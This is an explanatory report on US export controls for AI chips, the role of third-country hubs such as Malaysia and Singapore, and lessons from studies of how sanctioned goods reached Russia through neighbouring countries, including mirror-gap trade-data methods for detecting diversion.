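# Third-country hubs in the control of AI chips: diversion and enforcement

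## AI chip controls and the countries between seller and buyer

Export controls on AI chips require companies to get a government licence before sending the processors that train and run advanced AI systems to certain countries or customers. The United States has applied such controls to China since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Many of the chips they cover pass through Singapore, Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, or stay there in data centres that rent out computing power to customers abroad. A third country in either role is a hub. Whether hubs undermine the American controls or can help to enforce them is disputed.

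### Why governments control chips

Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, running together for weeks or months, and serving the finished model to users takes many more. Unlike algorithms and data sets, which anyone can copy and send across a border in seconds, chips have to be manufactured, packed and shipped. Few firms can make the best ones. Nvidia and AMD, both American, design most of the AI chips on the open market, and both rely on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, makes Nvidia's H200, the chip at the centre of the current dispute over sales to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

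The official purpose of the controls is military. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) tightened them in October 2023, it argued that models trained on advanced chips could improve the design of weapons of mass destruction and speed up battlefield decisions. Its examples included automatic target recognition and the guidance of hypersonic missiles. Some commenters doubted that the controls would work. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign producers, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap left by American firms. BIS replied that it shared the concern about unilateral controls and would keep them as narrow as it could. The warning looks more credible now, because James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, described a Chinese market that domestic chips already dominated.

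### How US law follows a chip abroad

US jurisdiction over an item continues after it leaves the country. BIS regulates exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a single foreign country, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* sets out. A trader in Kuala Lumpur who sells American AI servers to a buyer in Shenzhen therefore needs a US licence, even if no American takes part in the sale.

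BIS reads the word "transfer" broadly. One company argued in its comments that sending a machine to a local repair shop should not count, because the repairer is not the end user. BIS disagreed, saying that repairing an item or storing it for somebody else is a use of it. But BIS added that if an item arrived in a country without needing a licence, a later move inside that country generally needs none either, unless the new user or the new use falls under a separate restriction. So where chips could enter a hub without a licence, an ordinary resale between two local firms could take place without BIS hearing of it. Violations can still be costly. Morrison Foerster report that a European company paid $1.5 million in January 2026 over a transfer inside China, in which its Chinese subsidiary passed chipmaking items to a factory on the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign parties that need a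 licence to receive US-controlled goods.

A chip made in Taiwan and sold in Malaysia may never touch American soil. BIS reaches it through the foreign-direct-product rule, whose text appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*. An advanced computing chip made abroad meets the product test in either of two ways:

- it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, for instance an American chip-design program; or
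- it comes from a plant in which a major component, meaning any equipment essential to production or testing, is itself the direct product of such technology.

Leading chip factories everywhere depend on American tools, so in practice the test covers nearly every advanced AI chip. Whether the rule applies also depends on the chip's destination. The November 2024 version applied when the seller had "knowledge" that the chip was bound for a listed country, or for a company anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in Macau or a D:5 country (one under a US arms embargo, such as China). BIS later extended the rule to all destinations, and its November 2026 rule on remote access and high-risk countries kept that scope, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026).

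A chip that meets these tests is subject to US rules, but whether it needs a licence depends on the type of chip, the destination, the user and the use. Much also depends on the seller's "knowledge". BIS defines this to include awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot escape the rules by declining to ask. A seller whom a customer has skilfully deceived may not have this knowledge, and hubs make such deception easier.

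### Measuring computing power

BIS sorts AI chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of operations that a chip can perform in a second, in trillions, times the bit length of the operation. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for AI data centres in 2023 and 2024, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so

TPP = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800.

Multiplying by the length of the numbers makes speeds comparable, because a chip typically works about half as fast when the numbers are twice as long. The H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which again gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. TPP excludes the doubled speeds that Nvidia also advertises for calculations that skip zeros.

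To add up stocks of different chips, researchers often use the H100-equivalent, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. Dividing a chip's TPP by 15,800 gives its approximate H100-equivalent. The figures below are based on the makers' published speeds.

| Chip | Trillion 8-bit operations a second | TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 0.15 |
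| Nvidia A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 0.32 |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 1.0 |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,920 | 1.3 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 2.3 |

Both measures are based on arithmetic performance and leave out memory. The H200 matches the H100's arithmetic performance but has larger and faster memory, which matters a good deal when a model is answering users rather than being trained. For the same reason, the H20 is more useful than its 0.15 suggests.

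### The controls on China since 2022

The October 7, 2022 rule restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, computers containing them, and equipment for making them. It covered a chip only if it had high processing power and also exchanged data with other chips at high speed. Nvidia responded by selling versions of its chips for China, the A800 and H800, that kept the processing power but exchanged data more slowly.

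In October 2023 BIS dropped connection speed as a criterion. The new rule put a chip in the strictest class if its TPP reached 4,800, or if it reached 1,600 with a "performance density" of at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, and BIS added it so that buyers could not assemble many small chips instead. A lower class for data-centre chips began at a TPP of 2,400 with a moderate density. The rule also extended the licence requirement to dozens of countries beyond China, including the Gulf states, and to companies with Chinese parents anywhere. Nvidia designed another chip for the Chinese market, the H20, with a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold. In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip.

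It then became harder to tell where US policy was heading. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme, never came into use. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence after all. It reversed itself in July, when Nvidia announced officials had promised to grant the licences, and in August President Trump said the government would take 15 per cent of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers.

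The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from January 15, 2026, turned that decision into law. For chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, BIS moved applications for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The limits sit just above AMD's MI325X and far below Nvidia's newer B200. An applicant has to certify, among other things, that:

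- exports will not delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity from them;
- shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of the number shipped for use in the United States;
- the recipient will screen its own customers and block unauthorised remote access; and
- an independent American laboratory will test the chips in the United States before they leave.

The easing covers only chips exported from the United States, which incur a 25 per cent tariff when they enter the country on their way to China. Re-exports of the same chips to China from a third country still face a presumption of denial, as do sales to Chinese companies' operations abroad. A supplier might therefore get approval to ship H200s from the United States to Tencent in Shenzhen, but an application to ship them to a Tencent subsidiary in Singapore would face a presumption of denial.

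Few chips were sold directly to China at first. The Commerce Department approved 879,000 for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, of the more than 3.4 million requested, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). If all of them were H200s, that is 879,000 H100-equivalents. About 272,000 were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, which the Pentagon lists as linked to China's military. This is awkward for a policy with a military rationale. In its defence, the department said the January rule imposes significant additional security requirements. But in July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that exports of the H200 had been minimal so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

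By then much of the obstruction came from Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. In August China let ByteDance and Tencent take their first H200s, but it required most of the chips the United States allowed each company to buy, which James put at up to 100,000, to stay outside the mainland. AsiaOne reported in November that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to October 25 and then stopped shipping, and that about 600,000 H200s were said to be waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese import approval. If that quarter's sales included all 600,000, each chip would have sold for about $4,000. An H200 costs several times that, so either most of the stock is missing from the quarter's sales or the reported count is too high.

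Hubs still matter even though direct sales have opened. Chips stronger than the H200 remain under a presumption of denial for China, and Beijing's own limits give Chinese companies a reason to keep even licensed chips abroad.

### Three kinds of hub

Some hubs are places that goods pass through. In August 2025 American prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals over ALX Solutions, a California company set up 20 days after BIS began to require licences for the chips. According to Morrison Foerster's summary of the complaint, ALX sent chips to freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia and named the forwarders as the final recipients, while the money came from China and Hong Kong. The company failed a BIS check in Singapore on where the goods had gone. Other hubs exist only on paper. Prosecutors allege that a Florida company used fake contracts to invent end users in Malaysia and Thailand.

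Other hubs are places where the buying company is registered. In 2023, BIS cited credible reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries. The chips can be far from the buyer's registered address. Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2025 attributed 18 per cent of revenue to customers with billing addresses in Singapore, though shipments to Singapore made up less than 2 per cent. Most of that gap probably reflects legitimate centralised invoicing, but it makes sales by country a poor guide to where chips are. The legal test for a subsidiary is the location of its ultimate parent, which a seller may struggle to establish from ownership records.

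In the third kind of hub, chips are installed and rented out. A customer in China sends data over a network and receives results, and no chip crosses a border after the original delivery, so rules about the movement of goods fit this arrangement poorly. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) named Chinese use of data centres abroad as a concern but left most of it to later rules. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency said it aimed to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions.

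One country can be a transit point, a corporate base and a data-centre host. Singapore has a large port, many regional headquarters and its own data-centre industry. Malaysia appears in the smuggling cases as a transit point and has also become a major data-centre host. Hong Kong is a transit point for the mainland, but US export rules treat it as part of China, so the H200s in its warehouses count as already being in China.

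### Leak or control point

On one view, hubs are where chips escape the controls. A licence relies on what the buyer declares, and once the goods are abroad, BIS depends on forwarders, customs offices and resellers for information about them. A pallet of servers is small and worth millions of dollars. A front company costs little to form, as ALX's first shipments soon after its founding suggest, and its owners can replace it after an indictment. Hub governments earn money from trade and investment, many have close ties with China, and a re-export that breaks American law may not break theirs. Tighter rules in one country may only move the trade to another. Where customers rent the chips, even perfect control over the chips' movement would leave the computing power available to China.

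The opposing view is that the same geography helps enforcement. Few hubs matter, because a large AI data centre needs land, cheap electricity, good network connections and capital. These sites are also hard to hide or move quickly, since one with tens of thousands of chips draws as much power as a town. Morrison Foerster advises suppliers to check that a customer's power, cooling and floor space match the order, which would quickly rule out a freight forwarder's shed. Most importantly, hosts depend on American supply. Chips age quickly because each new generation is much better than the last, and a host that loses access has no equal alternative source. The United States can therefore make each delivery conditional on what happened to the previous one.

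The threat of a cut-off may not be believable, because it would cost American firms sales and Washington also wants the world to build its data centres with American technology. American leverage will also weaken as Chinese chips improve and become available for export.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of hub. The case for leakage is strongest for transit points and shell companies, where goods stay briefly and owners can disappear, while the case for control is strongest for hosts, which have large, immobile assets to lose. How far either view holds depends on how many chips leave the hubs, whether a host gains more from American supply than from Chinese customers, and whether anyone can check who is using the chips that stay.

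Trade with Russia since 2022 is the best-documented precedent, because a broad coalition restricted thousands of products within a few months and many countries' customs records show which goods then began to move through Turkey, the Gulf and Russia's neighbours. The United States later threatened to penalise banks in third countries for financing that trade, so researchers can compare how hubs behaved before and after the threat.

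## How restricted goods reached Russia through other countries after 2022

The European Union widened its sanctions on 23 February 2022, the day before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and had most of its new export bans in force by mid-March. The United States, Britain, Japan and other allies adopted their own lists. By the end of the year, the EU's bans affected 2,182 of about 5,400 product codes, including navigation instruments, aircraft parts and ski suits. Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Trade Sanctions* that the coalition eventually banned 36 per cent of Russia's pre-war imports by value. China, Turkey, the UAE and Kazakhstan did not join the coalition.

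Traders could still send restricted goods to Russia through a third country (rerouting), and Russian buyers could turn to similar goods from countries outside the coalition (supplier replacement). A hub government can limit rerouting by policing its traders. Limiting supplier replacement is a much larger thing to ask of it, because it would have to give up sales of its own factories' products.

### The routes

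The shortest detour ran through Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. All three belong with Russia and Belarus to the Eurasian Economic Union, a customs union with few internal border checks, so a dealer in Bishkek could import a German machine and put it on a lorry to Moscow with little risk of inspection. The main study of this trade, *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024), found that European exports to Armenia and Kyrgyzstan rose to several times their 2017–21 average. The three countries' own exports of restricted goods to Russia more than tripled relative to their exports of other goods.

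Restricted goods were still reaching Russia by this route in 2025. The coalition keeps a Common High Priority list of 50 kinds of goods that Russia needs for its weapons. According to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506* (2026), Kyrgyz imports of these goods from the EU in the first ten months of 2025 were almost 800 per cent above the pre-war level, and Kyrgyz exports of them to Russia were 1,200 per cent above it. Kyrgyzstan has a small economy and can have bought few such goods before the war, so the percentages are a poor guide to volume.

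Some goods never reached Central Asia. European exporters often send lorries to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan across Russia, and until February 2023 the EU let even goods with military uses travel that way. A lorry could leave Germany with papers for Bishkek and unload near Moscow. In this lost-in-transit trade, the country of departure records an export, but the named destination never records an arrival. It is cheaper than resale because nobody pays to haul the goods to Bishkek and back. Chupilkin and colleagues estimate that it made up about half of the additional European exports to the three neighbours.

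Exporters could also declare restricted goods as unrestricted ones. The EU banned sales to Russia of non-medical X-ray machines but not dental ones, for example, and a customs officer may not be able to tell them apart. If such mislabelling were common, exports under the 1,379 unrestricted customs codes next to restricted ones should have jumped. European exports to Russia under these codes instead fell by more than exports of other unrestricted goods, perhaps because firms feared having to prove that a shipment was legal. Exports under the same codes to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan became slightly more common, which could reflect either mislabelling or trade in correctly labelled goods that Russians could no longer buy directly. Chupilkin and colleagues concluded that misclassification mattered little in aggregate, but their test would not detect goods declared as something very different,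 such as a machine tool declared as furniture.

Farther from Russia's borders, trading companies in Turkey, the UAE, Hong Kong and Serbia took over sales that Western distributors had abandoned. Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues (2024), in *Decision to leave*, traced these sales through Russian customs declarations, which list the product and seller and often the brand. One American electronics brand had sold its phones and computers to Russia through a company in Ireland, although they were made in China, India and Vietnam. Sales from Ireland almost stopped after March 2022, but traders in Hong Kong, the UAE, Turkey and elsewhere then brought Russian imports of the brand back to roughly their pre-war level. Only the seller had to change, so the goods need not have passed through any country that had banned their sale. Across all Western brands, combinations of product, brand and seller's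 country that had not existed before the war accounted for 23 per cent of imports by value between March 2022 and the end of 2023.

China and Turkey also sold Russia their own goods. Their exports to Russia dipped in March and April 2022 but rose above the earlier trend by midsummer, with larger gains in restricted goods than in others. Heavy lorries are a clear case of Chinese products replacing Western ones. For many other products, a rise in Chinese exports could reflect sales of either Chinese brands or Western brands shipped from Chinese warehouses.

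### The triple comparison

A surge in German exports to Kyrgyzstan is suspicious, but evasion is only one possible cause. To isolate the part connected with sanctions, Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov took the monthly exports of the EU and Britain, treated as a single seller, from January 2017 to December 2023. They split these by destination and by six-digit product code, which is fine enough to separate men's cotton shirts from synthetic ones. They then made three comparisons at once:

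- exports to Russia, or to the three neighbours, against exports to the rest of the world;
- the months after a ban against the months before it; and
- restricted products against unrestricted ones.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that exports of restricted goods to Kyrgyzstan triple after the bans, while exports of unrestricted goods there double. Restricted goods have then grown by a factor 1.5 times as large. Suppose also that in the rest of the world exports of restricted goods rise by 20 per cent and exports of unrestricted goods stay flat, because machinery happens to be selling well everywhere. That worldwide difference has nothing to do with Russia, so the method divides it out:

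(3.0 ÷ 2.0) ÷ (1.2 ÷ 1.0) = 1.25, an extra rise of 25 per cent.

The study does this for thousands of products in one regression. The regression controls separately for each destination in each month, each product in each month, and the usual level of trade in each product with each destination.

Chupilkin and colleagues found that European exports of restricted goods to the three neighbours rose by 20 to 45 per cent relative to exports of other goods, depending on whether the restricted goods were dual-use (suited to both civil and military purposes), industrial or luxury. Direct exports of restricted goods to Russia fell further than those of other goods, by about a quarter for luxury goods and almost nine-tenths for industrial goods.

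The monthly results strengthen the evidence for a link with sanctions. Restricted and unrestricted exports to the neighbours moved together before the invasion. A gap opened in April 2022, grew until the end of the summer, and began to narrow in March 2023, just after the EU restricted the transit of dual-use goods through Russia. New supply routes therefore took two to four months to set up. *The Eurasian roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2023), an earlier version with data only to the end of 2022, put the extra rise at 30 per cent, and a further year of data did not overturn that finding.

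### Innocent explanations for the surge

Neither wartime growth nor a general rise in local demand can account for the extra 20 to 45 per cent. The war did bring money into the neighbouring economies, which raised their imports. In Armenia and Kyrgyzstan the additional trade from advanced economies was itself equivalent to between 8 and 11 per cent of GDP in 2022. But a general boom raises imports of furniture as well as machine tools, and the estimate removes any change common to all products in a given destination and month. It also removes any worldwide change in demand for a given product in a given month, such as a rush to buy drones.

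Comparing restricted goods with other goods does not rule out the possibility that local demand happened to shift towards restricted products from the spring of 2022. If Kazakhstan had started a factory-building programme that April, its imports of machine tools would have grown faster than its other imports without any evasion. It is hard to believe that demand shifted this way for dual-use, industrial and luxury goods all at once. Other evidence also counts against this explanation. Exports of the same kinds of goods from Russia's neighbours to Russia rose sharply, and about half of the additional European goods never reached the countries that had supposedly ordered them.

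The exit of Western firms is harder to rule out as an explanation. Many companies left Russia though no law required it. A manufacturer that had supplied Kazakhstan from a warehouse in Moscow might close the warehouse and ship directly to Almaty, and European customs would then record a new but legitimate export to Kazakhstan. The triple comparison removes this effect only if sellers of restricted and unrestricted goods left Russia at the same rate, and makers of advanced equipment may well have left more readily.

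Departures also bias the estimate in the other direction. Russians still wanted unrestricted products from the firms that had left, and intermediaries supplied those too. In the customs declarations that Chupilkin and colleagues sorted by brand, traders in neutral countries replaced 25 per cent of the lost direct trade in unrestricted Western goods, compared with 20 per cent for dual-use and industrial goods. The triple comparison uses unrestricted goods as its baseline, so if they were also rerouted through Central Asia, it subtracts that rerouting. The extra 20 to 45 per cent is therefore good evidence that the bans caused rerouting, but it does not measure its total amount.

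### How much of the lost trade came back

*The Eurasian Roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2025), the latest version of the neighbours study, found that resale through the three countries and lost-in-transit trade together offset less than 10 per cent of the sanctions' impact, but more than half for many products.

These findings are compatible with a large surge in sales to Russia's neighbours, because those countries had been small customers. Suppose Europe had sold $100 million of restricted goods to Russia and $5 million to the neighbours. If sales to Russia fell by $70 million and sales to the neighbours doubled, the extra $5 million would replace only 7 per cent of the loss.

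The average also combines products with very different replacement rates. In the 2024 version, additional exports to the neighbours replaced more than half of the lost direct sales in over 450 product codes. They replaced all of the lost sales of portable computers and more, and about 60 per cent of the lost sales of printers and porcelain tableware. Exports of cars with large engines to the neighbours rose by $274 million, while direct sales fell by $606 million. Many of the other products were traded in small amounts, so hundreds of them could have high replacement rates without changing the total much.

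Hubs as a whole may have supplied a substantial share of restricted goods even if the figure for one group of hubs is low. Egorov and colleagues used Russian customs records to the end of 2023 to estimate the combined effect of all routes. Imports of a product from a country that had banned its sale to Russia fell by 55 per cent relative to other imports. Total imports of the affected products, from any country, fell by 27 per cent, so other routes and suppliers made up about half of the loss.

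| Source | What the figure counts | Share of lost trade replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Chupilkin and colleagues, 2025 | European goods sent to, or supposedly to, Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan | Under 10% |
| Chupilkin and colleagues, by brand | Western-branded dual-use and industrial goods from traders in neutral countries | 20% |
| Chupilkin and colleagues, by brand | Dual-use and industrial goods under non-Western brands | 26% |
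| Egorov and colleagues | Restricted products by all routes and from all suppliers | About half |

The studies use different product lists and baselines, so the rows cannot be added into a total. Still, the two brand figures together come to 46 per cent, close to the estimate by Egorov and colleagues.

The two studies agree less well on how the trade recovered. Russian customs records list where a product was made as well as where it was shipped from. Egorov and colleagues used them to show that rerouting accounted for almost all of the increase in restricted goods from friendly countries, and that about two-thirds of the increase consisted of goods made in countries that had imposed sanctions. The brand study found that supplier replacement was somewhat larger than rerouting. Part of the difference is probably due to how the studies measured growth. Egorov and colleagues estimated proportional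 growth, which gives great weight to flows that start near zero, as most rerouted trade did. The brand study added up dollars, which gives more weight to a modest percentage rise in China's already large sales. The dollar totals are the better guide to what Russia obtained, but the records of origin are better evidence that hubs were passing on goods from sanctioning countries.

Half of the lost imports did not return. As a result, Russian firms that had imported the banned goods before the war lost about 14 per cent of their revenue relative to other firms, and the loss persisted through 2023.

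More recent figures are less complete. Russia allows "parallel imports", meaning branded goods that traders bring in without the brand owner's consent. *Russia's Market Loses Nearly Half of Imported Parallel Goods in 2025* (Kohanets) cites the Russian industry minister's figure of $20.9 billion for January to November 2025, down 45 per cent on a year earlier, as officials in Moscow tightened control of these supply routes. The Central Asian route, however, remained larger than it used to be. The Gaidar Institute (2025), a Russian research centre, found European deliveries to the three neighbours well above their 2021 level for most major goods.

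### What the detours cost

Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov measured prices by unit value, which is the value of a shipment divided by its quantity. The unit value of European exports to Russia rose by an extra 11 per cent under sanctions. The rise was only 3 per cent for European exports to the three neighbours, but around 70 per cent for the neighbours' exports to Russia. The middlemen's costs and profits probably account for much of that difference, though a shift towards more expensive products would also raise unit values.

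In the brand data, Western-branded goods became 20 to 25 per cent more expensive in Russia relative to the same products under other brands, an increase comparable to the tariffs that the United States and China imposed on each other in the late 2010s. A company's decision to leave raised the price of its goods but did not remove them from the market. The premium was 34 per cent for brands whose owners had announced a full withdrawal and 6 per cent for those whose owners had only paused new investment.

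Chinese sellers charged more too, but estimates of how much differ widely. Chupilkin and colleagues found an extra rise of 10 to 15 per cent for dual-use and industrial goods up to 2023. *From sanctions to price surges* (Korhonen and Simola, 2025), a Bank of Finland study, found often drastic increases even from countries that had imposed no sanctions. According to the study's figures for China, reported by The Moscow Times (2025), prices of export-controlled goods rose by 87 per cent for Russian buyers and 9 per cent for others between 2021 and 2024. In *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), who work with the KSE Institute at the Kyiv School of Economics, estimated that Russia paid about four times what China's other customers paid for goods on the high-priority list in 2025, a premium of about 300 per cent.

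Egorov and colleagues found no extra rise in the value per kilogram of restricted products as a whole. In *Working Around Sanctions*, Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025) found that Russia's import price index rose by 15.7 per cent between the first and second quarters of 2022, even though its new suppliers tended to be cheaper.

Unit values reflect both price and quality. If a Russian factory that used to buy simple Chinese lathes now buys advanced ones to replace German machines, the unit value of Chinese lathes rises even if no seller raises prices. If the factory buys inferior goods instead, the unit value falls, which hides any markup. Russia was also already paying China a premium for high-priority goods in 2021, before the bans. Most of the evidence points to higher prices, but the 300 per cent figure depends too much on method to be taken as the cost of sanctions.

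Higher prices also make the recovery in trade look larger than it was. If rerouted goods cost 25 per cent more and replace half of the lost value, they replace only 40 per cent of the lost quantity.

### Battlefield electronics

An arms factory needs specific components, and one parcel can hold thousands of chips. A route that carries too little to noticeably affect trade totals may therefore supply enough chips to keep a missile production line running.

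Russia's reported imports of high-priority goods fell by more than half in value and have not returned to their pre-war level, according to Risinger and Hilgenstock. China's share of these imports rose from 25–30 per cent to 75–85 per cent. The customs union was a minor route for these goods, and Risinger and Hilgenstock found little evidence that coalition exporters had moved their Russian sales there on a large scale. The main exception was network equipment, which Sweden, the United States and Latvia began to send to the region in larger quantities.

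Integrated circuits followed a different path, because China could not replace the Western ones. Before the war Russia bought its most sensitive chips mainly from the Netherlands, at about $20 million a month in 2021. That rose to $63 million in December, apparently because Russia was stockpiling. Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, found that Hong Kong then became the largest source, though its sales never matched the earlier Dutch ones. Hong Kong's chip trade consists largely of re-exports, so coalition companies probably made much of what it sent. This is the closest precedent for AI chips, because Russia wanted a product that friendly suppliers could not make and had to get it through a hub. The quantities are less comparable, because small parcels can supply an arms maker but not a large AI data centre.

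Trade through other hubs rose and fell within months. India's monthly sales to Russia of one group of high-priority goods, which includes electronic components and navigation equipment, did not exceed about $10 million in 2023. They reached $137 million in August 2024 and fell to $7 million in September, after the United States reportedly warned Indian banks. Malaysia's sales of bearings, optical parts and similar goods peaked at $20 million in August 2024 and were below $1 million in most months of 2025.

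No one has measured what share of Russia's military electronics arrived by rerouting. Hong Kong's role suggests that the share may have been far larger than for ordinary goods. The KSE Institute (2026) acknowledges that public trade data do not separate goods made by Chinese companies from Western goods that passed through China.

The supply of the most important parts may not have fallen at all. Egorov and colleagues found no significant decline in imports of a narrower set of components that Ukrainian military intelligence had identified as critical to Russian weapons. If anything, the value of these imports rose. Emlinger and Lefebvre found that countries outside the coalition had fully replaced the lost supply of two-thirds of strategic products, compared with one-third of all restricted products.

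These results conflict less than they seem to with the halving that the KSE Institute found. Egorov and colleagues used Russia's own customs records, whereas the KSE Institute used other countries' reported exports to Russia. The UAE, which supplied about 5 per cent of high-priority goods in 2023, publishes no product-level figures, and China and Hong Kong appear to report less than Russian customs recorded. Wartime demand also complicates the comparison. Russia wanted far more of these components after the invasion, so its imports could hold steady in value while the bans still kept its factories short.

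## Finding diversion by comparing two countries' trade records

When goods cross a border legally, the country they leave and the country they enter usually both record them. Researchers look for diversion by comparing the two official records, and they call the difference the mirror gap. The comparison is easy because most governments publish the figures, and a hub can prevent it only by withholding its statistics, as the UAE does at product level. But records of legal trade also disagree, and researchers spend most of their effort finding out why.

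### The calculation

The method has five steps:

1. Choose a product code. Customs offices nearly everywhere share the same six-digit codes. Nvidia classifies its AI servers under 8471.50 and its separate accelerator cards under 8473.30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia*.
2. Choose an exporting country, an importing country and a period.
3. Look up what the exporter recorded as sent to the importer, and what the importer recorded as received from the exporter.
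4. Subtract the exports from the imports to get the gap in dollars.
5. Divide the imports by the exports and take the natural logarithm:

log gap = ln(recorded imports ÷ recorded exports).

The dollar gap shows how much trade needs explaining. The log gap measures the proportional difference between the two records, so researchers can use it to compare a $1 million flow with a $1 billion one. It is zero when the records agree, 0.69 when the importer records twice as much as the exporter, and −0.69 when the importer records half as much. The contributions to a log gap add together, so an analyst who knows that freight costs account for 0.1 can subtract it.

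In ordinary trade the log gap tends to be slightly positive because exporters value goods at the port of departure, while importers' figures include freight and insurance. Customs offices also watch imports more closely than exports because they tax imports. A clearly negative gap is therefore suspicious in itself, but a positive one is suspicious only if it is large or opened recently.

### Goods that left Europe and did not arrive

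Lost-in-transit trade makes the gap (recorded imports minus recorded exports) negative. Dealers could describe the goods truthfully as long as they gave a false destination, so European customs recorded exports that never showed up in the neighbours' import figures.

Chupilkin and colleagues calculated the log gap for each product, European country, destination and year. For Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, the gap stayed close to zero from 2017 to 2021. In 2022 it fell by more than 0.4, so recorded arrivals were less than about two-thirds of recorded departures, and it fell further in 2023. In each of those two years, more than $2 billion of goods were recorded as departing but not as arriving.

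For some products, most of the exports were missing from the destination countries' import records. Before the war, Armenia and Kyrgyzstan recorded receiving between 89 and 110 per cent of the exports that the EU and Britain reported sending them under one vehicle-parts code. In 2022 they recorded 30 per cent, a log gap of ln(0.30) = −1.20. For one group of engine parts, the share fell from 95 per cent to 17 per cent in a single year.

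Chupilkin and colleagues reached their estimate of about half for 2022–23 by dividing the missing goods by the abnormal rise in exports to the three neighbours. Suppose Europe normally sends Armenia $10 million of a product a year, and Armenia records all of it. Exports then jump to $30 million, but Armenia records only $20 million. The abnormal rise is $20 million, and the missing goods are $10 million, or half of it. The other $10 million of the rise did reach Armenia. Dealers may have resold it to Russia, but those resales would not show up in the gap between European and Armenian records.

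Both restricted and unrestricted goods went missing in transit, but Chupilkin and colleagues estimate that the incidence was 30 to 50 per cent higher for restricted product groups. In their strictest test, which removes any change common to all goods moving between two particular countries, the ratio of imports to exports fell by an extra 30 per cent or so for industrial goods. The extra fall for dual-use goods was only 18 per cent, below the headline range.

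If the destination records no imports, the ratio is zero and its logarithm is undefined, so the case drops out of the calculation. Chupilkin and colleagues counted these cases separately and found that after the sanctions, the three neighbours became about 6 percentage points more likely to record no imports where a European country had recorded an export.

The Russian evidence is convincing because the gap opened narrowly, in a pattern that careless record-keeping would not have produced. The effect was only about a tenth as large in other neutral countries bordering the customs union, perhaps because border posts there record whether goods leave the union. Europe's trade with India, which also trades heavily with Russia but has no land border with the customs union, showed no significant change. After the EU restricted the transit of dual-use goods through Russia in February 2023, losses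 of those goods fell relative to losses of others.

### Servers that reached China without leaving Malaysia

For AI chips the gap has the opposite sign. The main comparison comes from Epoch AI, an AI research institute, where Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25. Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The dollar gap is therefore $3.2 billion, and the log gap is

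ln(3.8 ÷ 0.6) ≈ 1.85.

The sign differs because the exporter has more reason than the importer to misdescribe the goods. A Malaysian trader who declared a shipment of controlled chips to China would create evidence of a breach of US law. Since July 2025 the trader would also have needed a Malaysian permit, according to Popular AI's *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers* (2026). The Chinese buyer has less to fear because selling export-controlled chips is not illegal in China, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes, and correct import papers make servers easier to resell and account for. A server can therefore be described falsely in Malaysia's export records but correctly in China's import records.

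Malaysian customs officers have found servers declared as components. In June 2026 they seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). In October they seized another 30 declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Officials said both shipments were bound for elsewhere in Asia but did not name China. If the servers had left under those labels, they would have been missing from Malaysia's recorded server exports but might have appeared among its exports of parts. A researcher can look for such mislabelling by checking whether Malaysia recorded exporting more computer parts to China than China recorded importing from Malaysia.

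Analysts can also apply the method to the earlier leg of the journey. If smugglers sent servers from Taiwan with Malaysian papers but diverted them before they reached Malaysia, Taiwan would record exports that Malaysia never recorded as imports. That gap would be negative, as in the Russian case.

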